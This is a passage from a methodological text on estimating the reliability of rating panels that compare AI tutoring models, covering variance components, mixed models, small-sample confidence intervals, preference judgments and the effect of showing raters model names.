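Some of the estimated probabilities have much more evidence behind them than others. The tournament kept scheduling matches between the leading templates, which finds a winner efficiently but leaves other pairs almost untested. Judges compared the final top two in 55 of the 213 decisions, but the winner's estimated 100% chance of beating the Comprehension Monitor rests on one direct comparison. Some of the published probabilities are also inconsistent. The Baseline has a 100% chance of beating the Comprehension Monitor and an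 85% chance of beating the Socratic Guide, which should make the Socratic Guide the stronger of those two. Yet the table gives the Comprehension Monitor a 55% chance of beating the Socratic Guide, and no judge compared them. The finding that the top two templates beat the Baseline rests on 20 decisions and is much more reliable than the order of the bottom three.

*Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) crosses three models (ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek) with three strategies for teaching programming: examples, explanations with analogies, and Socratic questions. This design can show whether the models' ranking changes with the strategy. But each strategy has only one prompt and its own criteria for judging the replies, so a difference between strategies could come from the teaching, the prompt's wording or the criteria.

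### The same models under two instructions

*When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, describes the largest of these crossed designs, a benchmark called TutorMoments. It is built from transcripts of human tutors teaching mathematics to children. Experienced teachers marked moments when the tutor should have made the task more accessible (scaffolding) or asked more of the student (pushing for rigor). Where the teachers disagreed, Ai2, the research institute that released the benchmark, took the majority view. A language model then takes over from the human tutor for three turns, while another model plays the student. Every model tested as a tutor starts from the same conversation, so none has an easier history than the others.

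Seven models went through 520 such moments, half of each type, under two system instructions. The plain one told them to use everything they knew about great tutoring. The other, called evaluation-aware, explained when to scaffold, when to push for rigor, and the danger of helping too much. No teacher rated the resulting dialogues. An automated judge, Claude Opus 4.8, described each tutor's moves and classified them. These are its figures for how often each model pushed for rigor, without excessive help, at the 260 moments that called for it:

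| Tutor | Plain instruction | Evaluation-aware instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 79% |
| GPT 5.5 | 5% | 53% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 2% | 40% |

The average score rose from 12% under the first instruction to 63% under the second, so the instruction mattered more than the choice among these models. The ranking also changed, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 moving from fifth to second. Treating the fourteen scores as a crossed design gives a variance component of about .009 for models and .007 for model × instruction, including some sampling noise. The interaction is a little over 40% of the two combined, similar to the .08 out of .20 in the running example. Part of the interaction comes from reordering, and part from the models spreading out more under the second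 instruction. The correlation between the models' scores under the two instructions is about .73.

The strategy the models used also changed. Under the plain instruction, explaining made up 13% to 34% of a model's moves. Under the other instruction, it made up 3% to 15% of moves for most models, which instead asked students to justify their answers about three to five times as often as the human tutors did.

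It is harder to say how much of this is an effect of strategy. The evaluation-aware instruction changed both the strategy and the wording, and it also described what the judge would look for, much as the winning template in the tournament matched its rubric. On human lessons, the judge found only 55% of the pushes for rigor that teachers had noted. If it detects a request for justification more easily than a tutor's decision to hold back, the evaluation-aware instruction would look better than it was. Claude Opus 4.8 also judged its own tutoring and ranked first. A tutor could both scaffold and push for rigor within its three turns without penalty, so a model could score well without adapting much. Claude Opus 4.8 varied its mix of moves between the two types of moment about equally under both instructions, although its rigor score quadrupled.

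### Separating strategy from wording

To separate the effect of a strategy from the effect of its wording, a panel needs at least two wordings of each strategy and must use every wording with every model in every scenario. Wordings are nested within strategies, because a paraphrase of "guide by questions" can't also be a paraphrase of "explain directly".

Here are two invented sets of results, showing Model A's lead over Model B in scale points:

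| | Questions, wording 1 | Questions, wording 2 | Explaining, wording 1 | Explaining, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Case 2 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

If a study used only the first wording of each strategy, the results would be +0.5 and −0.3 in both cases, and the analyst would conclude that A is better at asking questions and B at explaining. That conclusion is right in Case 1, but in Case 2 the models are reacting to the phrasing, and the strategy makes almost no difference. With one wording per strategy, the analyst can estimate only the sum of the model × strategy and model × wording variance components. A second wording lets the analyst estimate model × wording separately and subtract it.

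With two strategies, two wordings of each, five models and ten scenarios, the panel needs 200 dialogues, four times as many as the running example. Using five scenarios would reduce this to 100. Either version is enough to separate the two interactions but not to measure them precisely, because with five models the estimate for wording is based on eight independent comparisons and the estimate for strategy on only four. Adding wordings would improve the wording estimate, but only more models or more strategies would improve the strategy estimate.

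The wordings must fit every scenario, so details of one learner's problem should go in the scenario rather than the system instruction. Before the dialogues start, teachers should check that the wordings are equivalent, as they would for rating instructions. Afterwards, coding the transcripts will show how often each model followed its instruction. Dialogues in which a model didn't follow its instruction should stay in the analysis under the strategy it was assigned. If they were dropped, Model E would be scored only on the three scenarios in which it asked questions, and not on the seven in which it gave the answer away.

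## Estimating the components from real rating data

The variance components in the running example are invented. With a real panel, an analyst has only a table of ratings and has to estimate the components from it.

### Mean squares in a complete table

The oldest method, analysis of variance, reduces the 150 ratings to seven mean squares, one for each effect. The mean square for models is the variance of the five models' average ratings multiplied by 30, the number of ratings per model. To compute that variance, the sum of squared deviations is divided by 4 rather than 5, because five averages have four degrees of freedom, or independent comparisons.

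Five averages would differ somewhat even if the models were equally good, because some models suit the scenarios or the raters better. The expected value of a mean square therefore contains several components, each multiplied by the number of ratings that share one such effect:

| Mean square | Degrees of freedom | Expected value | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 | σ²(e) + 3σ²(mp) + 10σ²(mr) + 30σ²(m) | 8.65 |
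| Scenarios | 9 | σ²(e) + 3σ²(mp) + 5σ²(pr) + 15σ²(p) | 4.15 |
| Raters | 2 | σ²(e) + 10σ²(mr) + 5σ²(pr) + 50σ²(r) | 17.15 |
| Model × scenario | 36 | σ²(e) + 3σ²(mp) | 1.65 |
| Model × rater | 8 | σ²(e) + 10σ²(mr) | 1.90 |
| Scenario × rater | 18 | σ²(e) + 5σ²(pr) | 1.15 |
| Residual | 72 | σ²(e) | .90 |

It is easiest to solve these from the bottom up. The residual gives σ²(e) = .90 directly. For model × rater, 1.90 − .90 leaves 1.00, and dividing by 10 gives .10. For models, subtract both interaction mean squares, then add the residual back once because it has been subtracted twice:

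σ²(m) = (8.65 − 1.65 − 1.90 + .90) / 30 = .20

The mean squares here equal their expected values exactly. Real ones would scatter around them.

The Norwegian writing data that Huebner and colleagues analyzed make a good worked case, because two raters scored all 419 texts on all eight scales. The published mean squares are enough to recover every component by hand:

| Source | Mean square | Solution | Component |
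|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 9.62 | (9.62 − .41 − .47 + .15) / 16 | .56 |
| Rater | 16.34 | (16.34 − .41 − 17.15 + .15) / 3,352 | −.0003 |
| Scale | 139.44 | (139.44 − .47 − 17.15 + .15) / 838 | .15 |
| Text × rater | .41 | (.41 − .15) / 8 | .03 |
| Text × scale | .47 | (.47 − .15) / 2 | .16 |
| Rater × scale | 17.15 | (17.15 − .15) / 419 | .04 |
| Residual | .15 | .15 | .15 |

The raters' mean square, 16.34, is the third largest in the table, yet their variance component is essentially zero (printed as 0.00 in the tutorial). Almost all of the mean square comes from the rater × scale interaction. The tutorial's separate analysis of each scale shows that this interaction is mainly in punctuation, where the rater variance was .21, compared with .04 or less for the other seven scales. The two raters therefore differed by about 0.65 points on punctuation and by much less on the others. Someone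 who read only the line for raters would wrongly conclude that the two raters had the same standards on every scale.

### Mixed models for incomplete tables

The subtraction method needs a complete table, and real panels rarely produce one. Raters drop out, or each rater reads only some of the dialogues. The usual replacement is a linear mixed model, which a researcher can fit with the lme4 package for the statistical language R:

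```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|scenario) + (1|rater)
           + (1|model:scenario) + (1|model:rater)
           + (1|scenario:rater),
     data = ratings, REML = TRUE)
```

The 1 after the tilde is the grand mean. Each term in brackets adds one random effect per level, so `(1|rater)` gives every rater a severity. A colon marks an interaction. The formula omits the three-way interaction because, with one rating per cell, that interaction is part of the residual.

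Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) finds the components that make the observed ratings most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates variances because it doesn't account for estimating the grand mean from the same data. REML corrects for this, much as dividing by 4 instead of 5 does for the five averages. In a complete table, it gives the same estimates as the mean squares unless one of those estimates is negative. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the two methods agreed to three decimals, and deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than .001.

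A Bayesian mixed model uses the same equation but adds a prior distribution for each component, which describes its plausible values before anyone sees the data. The model produces many draws, each a full set of components that fits the ratings. Calculating Eρ² from each draw gives a distribution for the coefficient, and hence an interval. *Knowledge without Wisdom* obtained its intervals this way.

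For incomplete data, maximum likelihood may be good enough, and it is simpler than Bayesian estimation. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2025) compared three approaches in *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* and preferred maximum likelihood with Monte Carlo intervals, which are computed by simulating the uncertainty in the estimated components. An earlier version of the study, *How to estimate ICCs for interrater reliability from incomplete designs*, recommends this only for continuous scores. For yes-or-no ratings, the Bayesian method was more accurate but slow.

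No method makes up for having very few raters. *Interrater reliability for multilevel data* (2022) reports simulations in which small numbers of raters were the main source of bias. Deliberately collecting incomplete data, which lets the same number of ratings come from more people, removed most of the difficulty.

### Which ratings must overlap

An incomplete table can support a full analysis only if the right ratings overlap:

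| To separate | From | The panel needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rater severity | Model quality | Raters who score several models, so that shared raters link all the models |
| A rater's opinion of a model | The residual | The same rater scoring the same model in at least two scenarios |
| Model × scenario | The residual | At least two raters reading the same dialogue |
| A rater's opinion of a scenario | The residual | The same rater scoring at least two models in the same scenario |

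Suppose Rater 1 scores only Models A and B, while Raters 2 and 3 score only C, D and E. If A and B average a point higher, they may be better tutors, or Rater 1 may be lenient, and the ratings alone can't show which. The software still produces estimates, dividing the one-point difference between the two explanations by assuming that all three raters' severities come from one distribution and are unrelated to the models' quality.

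Links can be indirect. If Rater 1 scores A and B, and Rater 2 scores B and C, then adding A's lead over B to B's lead over C gives A's lead over C. The error variances also add, so a chain of four equally precise links has twice the standard error of a single link.

If every rater sees only one model, nothing links the models. With three separate raters for each model, the analysis can estimate only the sum of severity and opinion, and severity counts as error in comparisons between models. This raises the relative error from .088 to .190 and the standard error of a difference from .42 to .62 points, so Model E's one-point deficit is no longer significant. With only one rater per model, the analysis cannot separate even this sum from σ²(m), which is how the misleading coefficient of .83 arose in the discussion of rater assignment.

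A common solution is to divide the work into blocks, with every rater in a block scoring everything in it. Shin and Raudenbush (2015), in *Confidence Bounds and Power for the Reliability of Observational Measures*, work out the statistics for classroom observations, using a study of 240 classrooms in six states with about four raters per state. Their reliability coefficient applies to comparisons between classrooms in the same block. In a tutoring panel, each block should therefore have its own scenarios but include all five models, so that models are always compared within a block.

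For the running example, fifteen raters could each take two scenarios and read all five dialogues in both. Each scenario would have three raters, for a total of 150 ratings, as before. Every rater sees every model twice, and if the scenarios are paired suitably, the raters link all ten scenarios. Eρ² rises from .69 to .76 and Φ from .49 to .67. These values are nearly as good as those of the earlier design with thirty raters (.77 and .70), and this design can separate a scenario's difficulty from the strictness of its raters.

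*Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses*, a tutorial, notes that the free program urGENOVA accepts missing data but does not calculate the coefficients, while another, G-String V, calculates them but does not accept missing data. A mixed model avoids this problem, since the coefficients can be calculated from its estimated components in a few lines of code. The divisors must match the actual design, because a tutoring model's thirty ratings may come from three raters or fifteen.

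### Five models, four degrees of freedom

Educational studies usually measure hundreds of people, but a tutoring panel may compare only five models. That gives five observations of how models differ, however many ratings the panel collects.

Shin and Raudenbush derived an exact confidence interval for the simpler design in which raters are the only facet. If J is the number of things measured and K the number of raters, the limits are

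1 − (1 − estimated reliability) × F

where F takes its upper and lower 2.5% points, with J − 1 and (J − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom. The error in the running example combines three mean squares, so this exact result doesn't carry over. But if we treat the error as known, F becomes a chi-square value divided by its degrees of freedom, which are 4 for five models.

A chi-square variable with 4 degrees of freedom falls between .484 and 11.14 in 95% of cases. The estimated Eρ² is .6936 before rounding, so one minus the estimate is .3064, and the limits are

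lower: 1 − .3064 × 11.14/4 = .15

upper: 1 − .3064 × .484/4 = .96

The panel could be nearly useless for ranking models in general or close to perfect. More models would narrow the interval, even with the estimate unchanged:

| Models | 95% interval when the estimate is .69 |
|---|---|
| 5 | .15 to .96 |
| 10 | .35 to .91 |
| 20 | .47 to .86 |
| 42 | .55 to .81 |

For the 419 Norwegian texts, the mean squares give a generalizability coefficient of .92, and the same calculation puts it between .91 and .93.

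Even the interval from .15 to .96 is too narrow, because it treats the error as known when it is estimated from three mean squares. By Satterthwaite's approximation, that estimate has about 13 degrees of freedom. With F values for 4 and 13 degrees of freedom, the lower limit drops below zero, so the data are compatible with no differences between models.

The estimate is also biased downward, because five models will sometimes happen to be very similar, and the estimate then falls steeply. If the true Eρ² is .69, the average estimate over many panels would be .54, with the error treated as known and negative estimates set to zero. Collecting more ratings of the same five models helps only by raising the true coefficient. With nine raters instead of three, the estimate would be .81 and the interval .48 to .98.

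Gringras (2026) ran into this problem with real data in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested language models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three "scaffolds", programs that run a model through extra steps before it answers. For the five models with complete data, the generalizability coefficient for an overall safety score was .251, and resampling the models gave an interval from 0 to .879. The chi-square calculation gives almost the same range, 0 to .91. Using REML to keep a sixth model that lacked one benchmark raised the estimate to .37, with an interval from 0 to .89. Leaving out one benchmark instead gave .58. Gringras concluded that the data could not support using a single safety score to decide whether to release a model. That is reasonable, but an interval this wide is equally poor evidence that such a score is unreliable.

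A Bayesian analysis would give a tidier interval for five models, partly because of the prior. Anyone who reports one should repeat the analysis with a different prior for σ²(m) and show both results. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2020) found in *Comparing hyperprior distributions to estimate variance components for interrater reliability coefficients* that the number of raters in a study had more influence than the choice of prior. Recruiting more people is therefore the better remedy for raters, but a study can't always add more models to improve its estimate of σ²(m).

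### Are five named models a sample?

One could object that models A to E are the products a school could buy this year, not a random sample, so the variance "over models" refers to a population that no one can describe. Next year's models won't come from that population either. On this view, the interval from .15 to .96 has no meaningful interpretation.

The objection is largely right about σ²(m), and so about Eρ² and Φ, which both depend on it. It has much less force against the error variances. Whether Model A would still beat Model B with other scenarios and other raters is a sensible question about two named products. The answer depends on σ²(mp), σ²(mr) and σ²(e), and requires a population of scenarios and raters but none of models. (A pooled estimate does assume that the five models are about equally erratic, which the analyst can check by calculating the error for each pair separately.)

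Treating the models as fixed means removing `(1|model)` from the formula and replacing the 1 after the tilde with `0 + model`. The interactions with scenario and rater stay random. The output then includes an average for each model instead of a variance over models.

A panel with few models should report those averages, the difference between each pair with its confidence interval, and the estimated error components. If it also reports a coefficient, it should include the coefficient's confidence interval. Messing likewise reports D-study results as standard errors and confidence intervals.

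These figures are uncertain too, and the earlier threshold of .82 points for a significant difference did not account for that. With 13 degrees of freedom, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.16 and the threshold to .91. The interval for Model E's one-point deficit is then about 0.1 to 1.9 points, and the interval for A's 0.3-point lead over B is −0.6 to 1.2. The standard error of .42 could plausibly be anywhere from .30 to .68. Most of that uncertainty comes from the model × rater mean square, which has only eight degrees of freedom with three raters, compared with 56 in the design with fifteen.

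Researchers with a small human panel will not estimate its error as precisely as Anand did with nine judges and about 350,000 judgments, but they can improve the estimate by recruiting more raters.

### Negative and zero estimates

Estimating a variance by subtraction can give a negative number, as with the Norwegian raters, even though a true variance can't be negative. A negative estimate usually means that the true component is small, but with only five models it can also happen by chance. With the invented components and the error treated as known, about one panel in eight would produce a negative estimate for models even though the true value is .20. If all five models were equally good, about six panels in ten would produce one.

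Researchers usually set negative estimates to zero before calculating coefficients. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, did this, following Brennan and Cronbach. REML estimates in lme4 can't go below zero, and the software warns of a "singular fit" when one reaches zero. A Bayesian estimate normally stays above zero, partly because of the prior, so it can make a component look real when the data don't support it.

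An estimated variance component of zero for models is weak evidence that the models are equally good. Even if the panel's estimate of Eρ² were zero, the chi-square interval would still reach .88. The differences between the models' averages, with their intervals, show much more directly how large a gap the panel could have missed.

Some zeros come from faults in data collection. Anand asked language-model judges to score the same answers three times and found that 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies. The service that handled the requests had stored the first reply and sent it again, which made the judges look almost perfectly consistent. Human raters could also look falsely consistent if they could see their earlier scores when they rated a dialogue again.

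### Scores near the top of the scale

All these methods treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, and assume that effects are roughly normal. Shin and Raudenbush illustrate their interval with classroom ratings whose medians were around 3 or 4 on a seven-point scale, where normality is a fairly safe assumption. It is less safe for good AI tutors, which may score mostly 6s and 7s.

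Suppose each rating starts as a continuous impression with a standard deviation of one point, which the rater rounds to a whole number no higher than 7. Two tutors whose average impressions are 3.5 and 4.5 will get average ratings about one point apart. Two tutors at 6.5 and 7.5 will get average ratings of 6.3 and 6.8, so half of the real difference is lost. The error variance also shrinks near the top of the scale because raters can't give an 8, so a single σ²(e) no longer describes every tutor.

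An ordinal mixed model handles this by estimating the underlying impression and the six cut-points that divide it into seven ratings. The variance components are then on the underlying scale, so a coefficient calculated from them is not comparable with one calculated from the raw scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends the ordinal model as a check when many scores lie at either end, along with publishing the distribution of scores. If the two analyses rank the tutors differently, the raw averages are not safe to use. Neither analysis can distinguish between tutors that get a 7 from everyone, so the panel would need harder scenarios or a more demanding rubric to tell them apart.

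### "Not applicable"

Raters in *LearnLM* could mark a statement as not applicable. A mixed model will run with those cells empty, but it assumes that, given the recorded data, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what the score would have been. The random deletion in the 3% test satisfies this assumption, but raters' reasons for marking a statement as not applicable often won't.

In the earlier example, Model E averaged 4.4 in the three scenarios where it guided the learner, 2.4 in the seven where it gave the solution away, and 3.0 overall. Some raters may think that a statement about discovering mistakes doesn't apply once the tutor has revealed them. If all three raters leave it blank in four of those seven dialogues, Model E's average rises from 3.0 to 3.4 over the remaining six, because the missing ratings all come from dialogues where it taught poorly.

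If the statement doesn't fit a scenario, such as when the learner has made no mistake, the organizers should drop it for all five models. Otherwise, the instructions should give the score for a tutor that removes the learner's chance to do something. Reporting the share of blanks for each model will show whether there is a problem, and repeating the analysis with the lowest score in place of each blank will show how much the blanks could affect the results.

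### Preferences instead of ratings

Many panels ask raters which of two tutors was better. If a preference reflects the difference between the two ratings that a rater would have given, then for Models A and B in one scenario it is

difference = (m_A − m_B) + (mp_A − mp_B) + (mr_A − mr_B) + (e_A − e_B)

When a rater chooses between two transcripts of the same scenario, the scenario's difficulty, the rater's severity and the rater's opinion of the scenario cancel, just as they do when we compare two models' averages in a crossed panel. The standard error in a crossed panel is .42 with either scores or preferences, so preferences alone don't improve precision there. They are more useful in sparse panels, because severity cancels within each comparison, even if the rater makes only one. They may also be more accurate if people find it easier to compare two transcripts than to score each one.

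A rater's preference for one model doesn't cancel out when the rater chooses between two models. In the earlier case, Models A and B are equally good, but Raters 1 and 2 each favor B by 0.6 points. If the other components keep their invented values, those two raters would choose B about 65% of the time and Rater 3 would choose it half the time, so B's overall win rate would settle near 60%.

To estimate this for two models, an analyst can fit a logistic mixed model to the choices:

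log-odds of choosing A = A's lead + order effect + scenario effect + rater effect

As in the LearnLM Team's analysis of preferences, the scenario effect stands for the scenario-by-model interaction, and the rater effect stands for the rater-by-model interaction. Leaving out the rater effect treats thirty choices by three people as if thirty people had each made one.

Anand tested preferences with language-model judges. Four judges compared each of twelve systems with the same opponent on 24 questions, and the analysis kept the eleven systems with complete data. Almost no disagreement about particular systems remained, with a system × judge component of .001 against .080 for systems. The maximum reliability for a single judge was .986, or .954 to .974 without the oldest systems. With scores instead of preferences, the maximum ranged from .80 to .93 on four sets of questions, even for the six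 most current judges. Comparing systems with a common opponent would not remove a judge's real liking for one system, so much of the disagreement in the scores may have come from judges using the scale differently, such as by spreading their scores more widely. However, the two tests used different groups of judges and systems, and teachers may favor a style of teaching more strongly than language models do.

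Preferences also add a source of error that separate ratings don't have, which is the order in which each pair is shown. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first, and for one system the gap was 25 points. The median of the 53 win-rate improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 7.0 points, less than the average effect of order. A tutoring panel can deal with this by showing each pair of transcripts in one order to half the raters and in the other order to the rest, and by including an order effect in the analysis.

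## What the coefficients mean when raters know the model

If the organizers of the invented panel had printed the model's name on every transcript, Eρ² would measure how dependably the panel ranks tutors whose names it knows, which may differ from how dependably it ranks the quality of their tutoring.

### Hidden facets

A hidden facet can stay the same throughout a study, or it can change only when another facet does. In *Making Inferences about Teacher Observation Scores over Time*, Briggs and Alzen (2018) use classroom observation to explain the second kind. Observers usually watch a few of a teacher's lessons and score each one. The time of year may affect the score, since classes can be restless just before a holiday, and some teachers have a bad week whatever they are teaching. Yet most generalizability studies of classroom observation have components for the teacher, the lesson and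 the rater, but none for the occasion.

If all of a teacher's observed lessons fall in one good week, every rater scores every lesson higher, and the analysis can't separate the effect of the week from the quality of the teaching. Variance that belongs in the error moves into the universe-score variance, and the coefficient rises. In Briggs and Alzen's equations, this shift occurs for any number of occasions, but it is complete only when all of a teacher's lessons share one occasion. If each lesson falls in a different week, good and bad weeks make the teacher's scores vary from lesson to lesson, and an ordinary analysis correctly counts that variation as error.

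A hidden facet can also affect the raters instead of what they rate. Briggs and Alzen cite work by Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey in which observers scored generously at first and soon became stricter. Time affected the observers' standards two to three times as much as it affected the teaching.

*Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) works out the algebra for an essay test with several raters but only one prompt. The measured differences between people then include how well each person suits that prompt. The same confounding would occur if the invented panel had used one scenario instead of ten. The apparent universe-score variance would be .20 + .25 = .45 and the apparent error (.10 + .90)/3 = .333, giving a reported Eρ² of .57. For ranking the models across scenarios in general, the correct value is .20/.783 = .26.

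Brennan calls this kind of bias structural, to distinguish it from statistical bias, in which a formula gives the wrong answer on average. Here, .57 is the correct coefficient for ranking the models on that one scenario, but the investigator had a broader universe in mind. More data of the same kind would not remove the bias. With thirty raters, the reported coefficient would be .93 and the correct one .41. Averaging coefficients calculated separately in ten studies, each with a different scenario, would not remove it either, because every coefficient would have the same bias.

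A panel that prints the model's name on every transcript has the same problem, however many raters and scenarios it adds.

### Shared and private label effects

A label effect is the change that the displayed source makes to a rating of the same dialogue. Part of it can be common to the raters. If teachers generally admire the company behind Model A, its dialogues gain from the name whoever reads them. Another part is private. Rater 1 may have had a bad experience with Model A last year and mark it down for that reason. (A rater who is kinder to every named tutor simply has a different severity, which cancels when the same raters score all the models.)

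Adding both parts to the equation for a rating gives

X = μ + (m + label) + p + r + mp + (mr + private) + pr + e

where *label* is the shared effect for a model and *private* is what one rater adds to or subtracts from it. A model keeps its name in every scenario and with every rater, so the shared effect behaves exactly like the model's quality, m. The ratings can reveal only the sum of the two, and the variance of that sum is the unblinded universe-score variance:

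σ²(m + label) = σ²(m) + σ²(label) + 2cov(m, label)

The last term is twice the covariance between quality and the shared label effect. It is positive if the better tutors also have the names raters favor, and negative if the worse ones do. The private effects are specific to each pair of model and rater, so they add to σ²(mr) and count as error. This simplest version of the argument leaves out, for example, the possibility that names matter more in dialogues that are hard to judge, which would change the other components too.

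The label effects here are as invented as the rest of the example. Let the shared effects have a variance of .12 and no relation to quality, and let the private effects have a variance of .03. Then

universe-score variance = .20 + .12 + 0 = .32

σ²(δ) = .25/10 + .13/3 + .90/30 = .0983

Eρ² = .32 / (.32 + .0983) = .76

(The last figure is .7649 before rounding.) The coefficient has risen from .69 to .76, so the panel with names looks more dependable than the blinded one. But the squared correlation between its averages and the models' blinded universe scores is only

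.20 / (.32 + .0983) = .48

For the blinded panel, this squared correlation equals Eρ², which is .69. Showing raters the models' names therefore makes the panel a worse guide to tutoring quality, but raises the usual measure of its reliability. The coefficients .76 and .48 have the same denominator but differ in whether the .12 is counted as a real difference between models or as error.

Label effects need not be dramatic to produce this much variance. Suppose that Models A to D tutor equally well and Model E is a point worse, which gives the .20. If the name adds about half a point to Model A, takes about half a point from Model B and leaves the other three alone, the shared variance is about .12 and has no covariance with quality. On average, the panel will then rate A a full point above B solely because of their names. With this amount of error, and treating the variance components as known,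 a difference of 0.87 points is enough to be significant.

Even weaker shared effects can raise the coefficient. The private effects increase the error variance by about 11%, so Eρ² rises whenever the universe-score variance grows by a larger percentage. If the shared effects are unrelated to quality, a standard deviation of just over 0.15 points is enough.

### Names that shrink, stretch or reverse the differences

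Raters might instead mark down an excellent but little-known tutor and mark up a weak but famous one. If this halves every true difference between the models, the shared effects have a variance of .05 and a covariance with quality of −.10. The universe-score variance falls to .20 + .05 − .20 = .05, and Eρ² falls to .34. The expected ranking is still correct, but a single panel is more likely to get the order wrong by chance because the error has not shrunk with the differences.

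The following table adds two more cases, with the private variance at .03 whenever the names are visible:

| What the names do | σ²(label) | cov(m, label) | Universe-score variance | Eρ² | Squared correlation with blinded universe scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (names hidden) | 0 | 0 | .20 | .69 | .69 |
| Add effects unrelated to quality | .12 | 0 | .32 | .76 | .48 |
| Halve the true differences | .05 | −.10 | .05 | .34 | .34 |
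| Increase the true differences by half | .05 | +.10 | .45 | .82 | .82 |
| Reverse the true differences | .80 | −.40 | .20 | .67 | .67, with the order reversed |

In the fourth case, reputation matches quality, and the ranking does become more dependable. The scores still exaggerate how much better the best tutors are, and some of the ranking's accuracy comes from what the raters already believed instead of what they read. In the last case, which needs implausibly large label effects, the panel ranks the worst tutor first. Its Eρ² is almost the same as that of a blinded panel that ranks this tutor last, so the coefficient can't be used to tell which ranking is correct.

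Model names can therefore raise the coefficient whether they mislead the raters or inform them, and the coefficient can be much lower even when the expected ranking is correct. An investigator who has only the unblinded ratings can't tell whether the names raised or lowered the coefficient. Eρ² alone doesn't show whether the names biased the scores, or in which direction.

### Knowing the name and knowing the source

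Raters who see a model's name may recall what they have heard about the model, and they can tell which other dialogues it produced. Labeling the transcripts "Tutor A" to "Tutor E" hides the models' reputations but still links dialogues from the same model, so a rater who reads a poor first dialogue by Tutor B may expect little from the next nine.

To avoid linking, organizers can give each transcript its own code. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* (2026) did this with 312 answers from three models, coded R001 to R312. The three orthodontists who had rated the answers then tried to identify the model behind each of 30 sampled answers. They were right 38%, 42% and 47% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, and the study concluded that the blinding had held. A test like this checks whether raters can name the model, but raters who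 can't may still be able to link its answers. A rater can notice that several replies open with the same kind of praise and treat them as the work of one tutor, without knowing which company made it.

Linking changes the variance components even when no rater has heard of any of the models. Suppose each rater forms an impression of each tutor from its first dialogue or two and partly repeats that impression later. Reactions that would have varied from dialogue to dialogue now stay the same across all ten scenarios, so they move from the residual to the model × rater component. If .09 moves, the residual falls from .90 to .81 and σ²(mr) rises from .10 to .19. The total variance of a single rating stays the same, but

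σ²(δ) = .25/10 + .19/3 + .81/30 = .115

Eρ² = .20 / (.20 + .115) = .63

The coefficient falls because averaging over scenarios reduces the residual but not a rater's settled opinion of a tutor. For the same reason, extra scenarios help less than before:

| Design | Eρ², dialogues not linked | Eρ², dialogues linked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 3 raters | .69 | .63 |
| 30 scenarios, 3 raters | .79 | .71 |
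| 10 scenarios, 9 raters | .81 | .78 |
| Unlimited scenarios, 3 raters | .86 | .76 |

Without linking, tripling the scenarios is almost as good as tripling the raters, but with linking, adding raters is clearly better because each new rater forms their own first impressions.

Raters' impressions of a model are independent only if they read the dialogues in different orders. If all three raters first meet Model B in scenario 7, where it does badly, they may carry the same low opinion into its other nine dialogues, and the analysis will count that shared opinion as part of Model B's quality. Reading order is then another hidden facet. In *Comparative Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Orthodontic Patient Communication* (2026), three raters received anonymized answers in the same random sequence. A shared sequence doesn't cause this problem as long as the raters can't recognize which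 answers come from the same model. If they can, giving each rater a different random order would keep most first impressions from being shared.

Showing raters the models' names also tells them which dialogues came from the same model, so all of these effects can occur at once. With a shared variance of .12, a private variance of .03 and .09 moved out of the residual, Eρ² is .72 and the squared correlation with blinded quality is .45. Because this Eρ² is so close to the blinded panel's .69, someone comparing the two might conclude that the names were harmless. With only five models, the estimates would be far too uncertain to distinguish .69 from .72 or even .76.

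Opposing effects may also complicate the evidence from journals. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, expected reviewers to agree more when they didn't know who had written a manuscript, because individual biases would have less influence. This should hold if biases differ from reviewer to reviewer, but if reviewers share a respect for famous authors, hiding the names should make them agree less. The analysis covered 44 reliability coefficients from 32 studies. Only two of the seven factors tested had a statistically significant effect, and the type of blinding was not one of them. Names may make little difference to agreement, or the two kinds of bias may roughly offset each other. Journals that hide authors' names probably also differ from other journals in ways that affect agreement, so the analysis can't distinguish between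 these explanations.

### When the names affect every tutor equally

Knowing the source might make raters kinder or harsher to all AI tutors alike, which wouldn't affect the ranking. If knowing the model names adds 0.3 points to every rating, the differences between models stay the same, and so does Eρ².

If knowing the model adds 0.3 to every rating, scores rise but the dependability coefficient, Φ, does not change, because it is calculated only from variances. Φ therefore excludes this error, although it is meant to include all the error in a model's score. A tutor with a blinded universe score of 3.8 would average about 4.1 and pass a school's threshold of 4, while Φ would still be .49. If the panel also includes transcripts of human tutors, the shift may no longer be uniform, since raters may treat human and AI tutors differently.

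Correlations between raters also don't change when one or both raters score uniformly higher or lower. In *Faculty Development*, a small study in medical education, two unblinded raters scored written evaluations of trainees in three phases. Their scores correlated at .95 and .97 in the first two phases and .68 in the third. Two blinded raters later scored the same evaluations about three points lower in every phase, compared with unblinded averages of around 17.6. The first pair's correlations could not have revealed this gap, however high they were. The gap may have nothing to do with blinding, because the blinded raters were different people and could simply have been stricter.

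### Recruiting more raters

Private label effects, such as individual teachers' personal reasons for liking or disliking Model A, mostly average out when there are many raters. With thirty raters instead of three, and the same ten scenarios and label effects as in the first case, Eρ² rises from .76 to .91.

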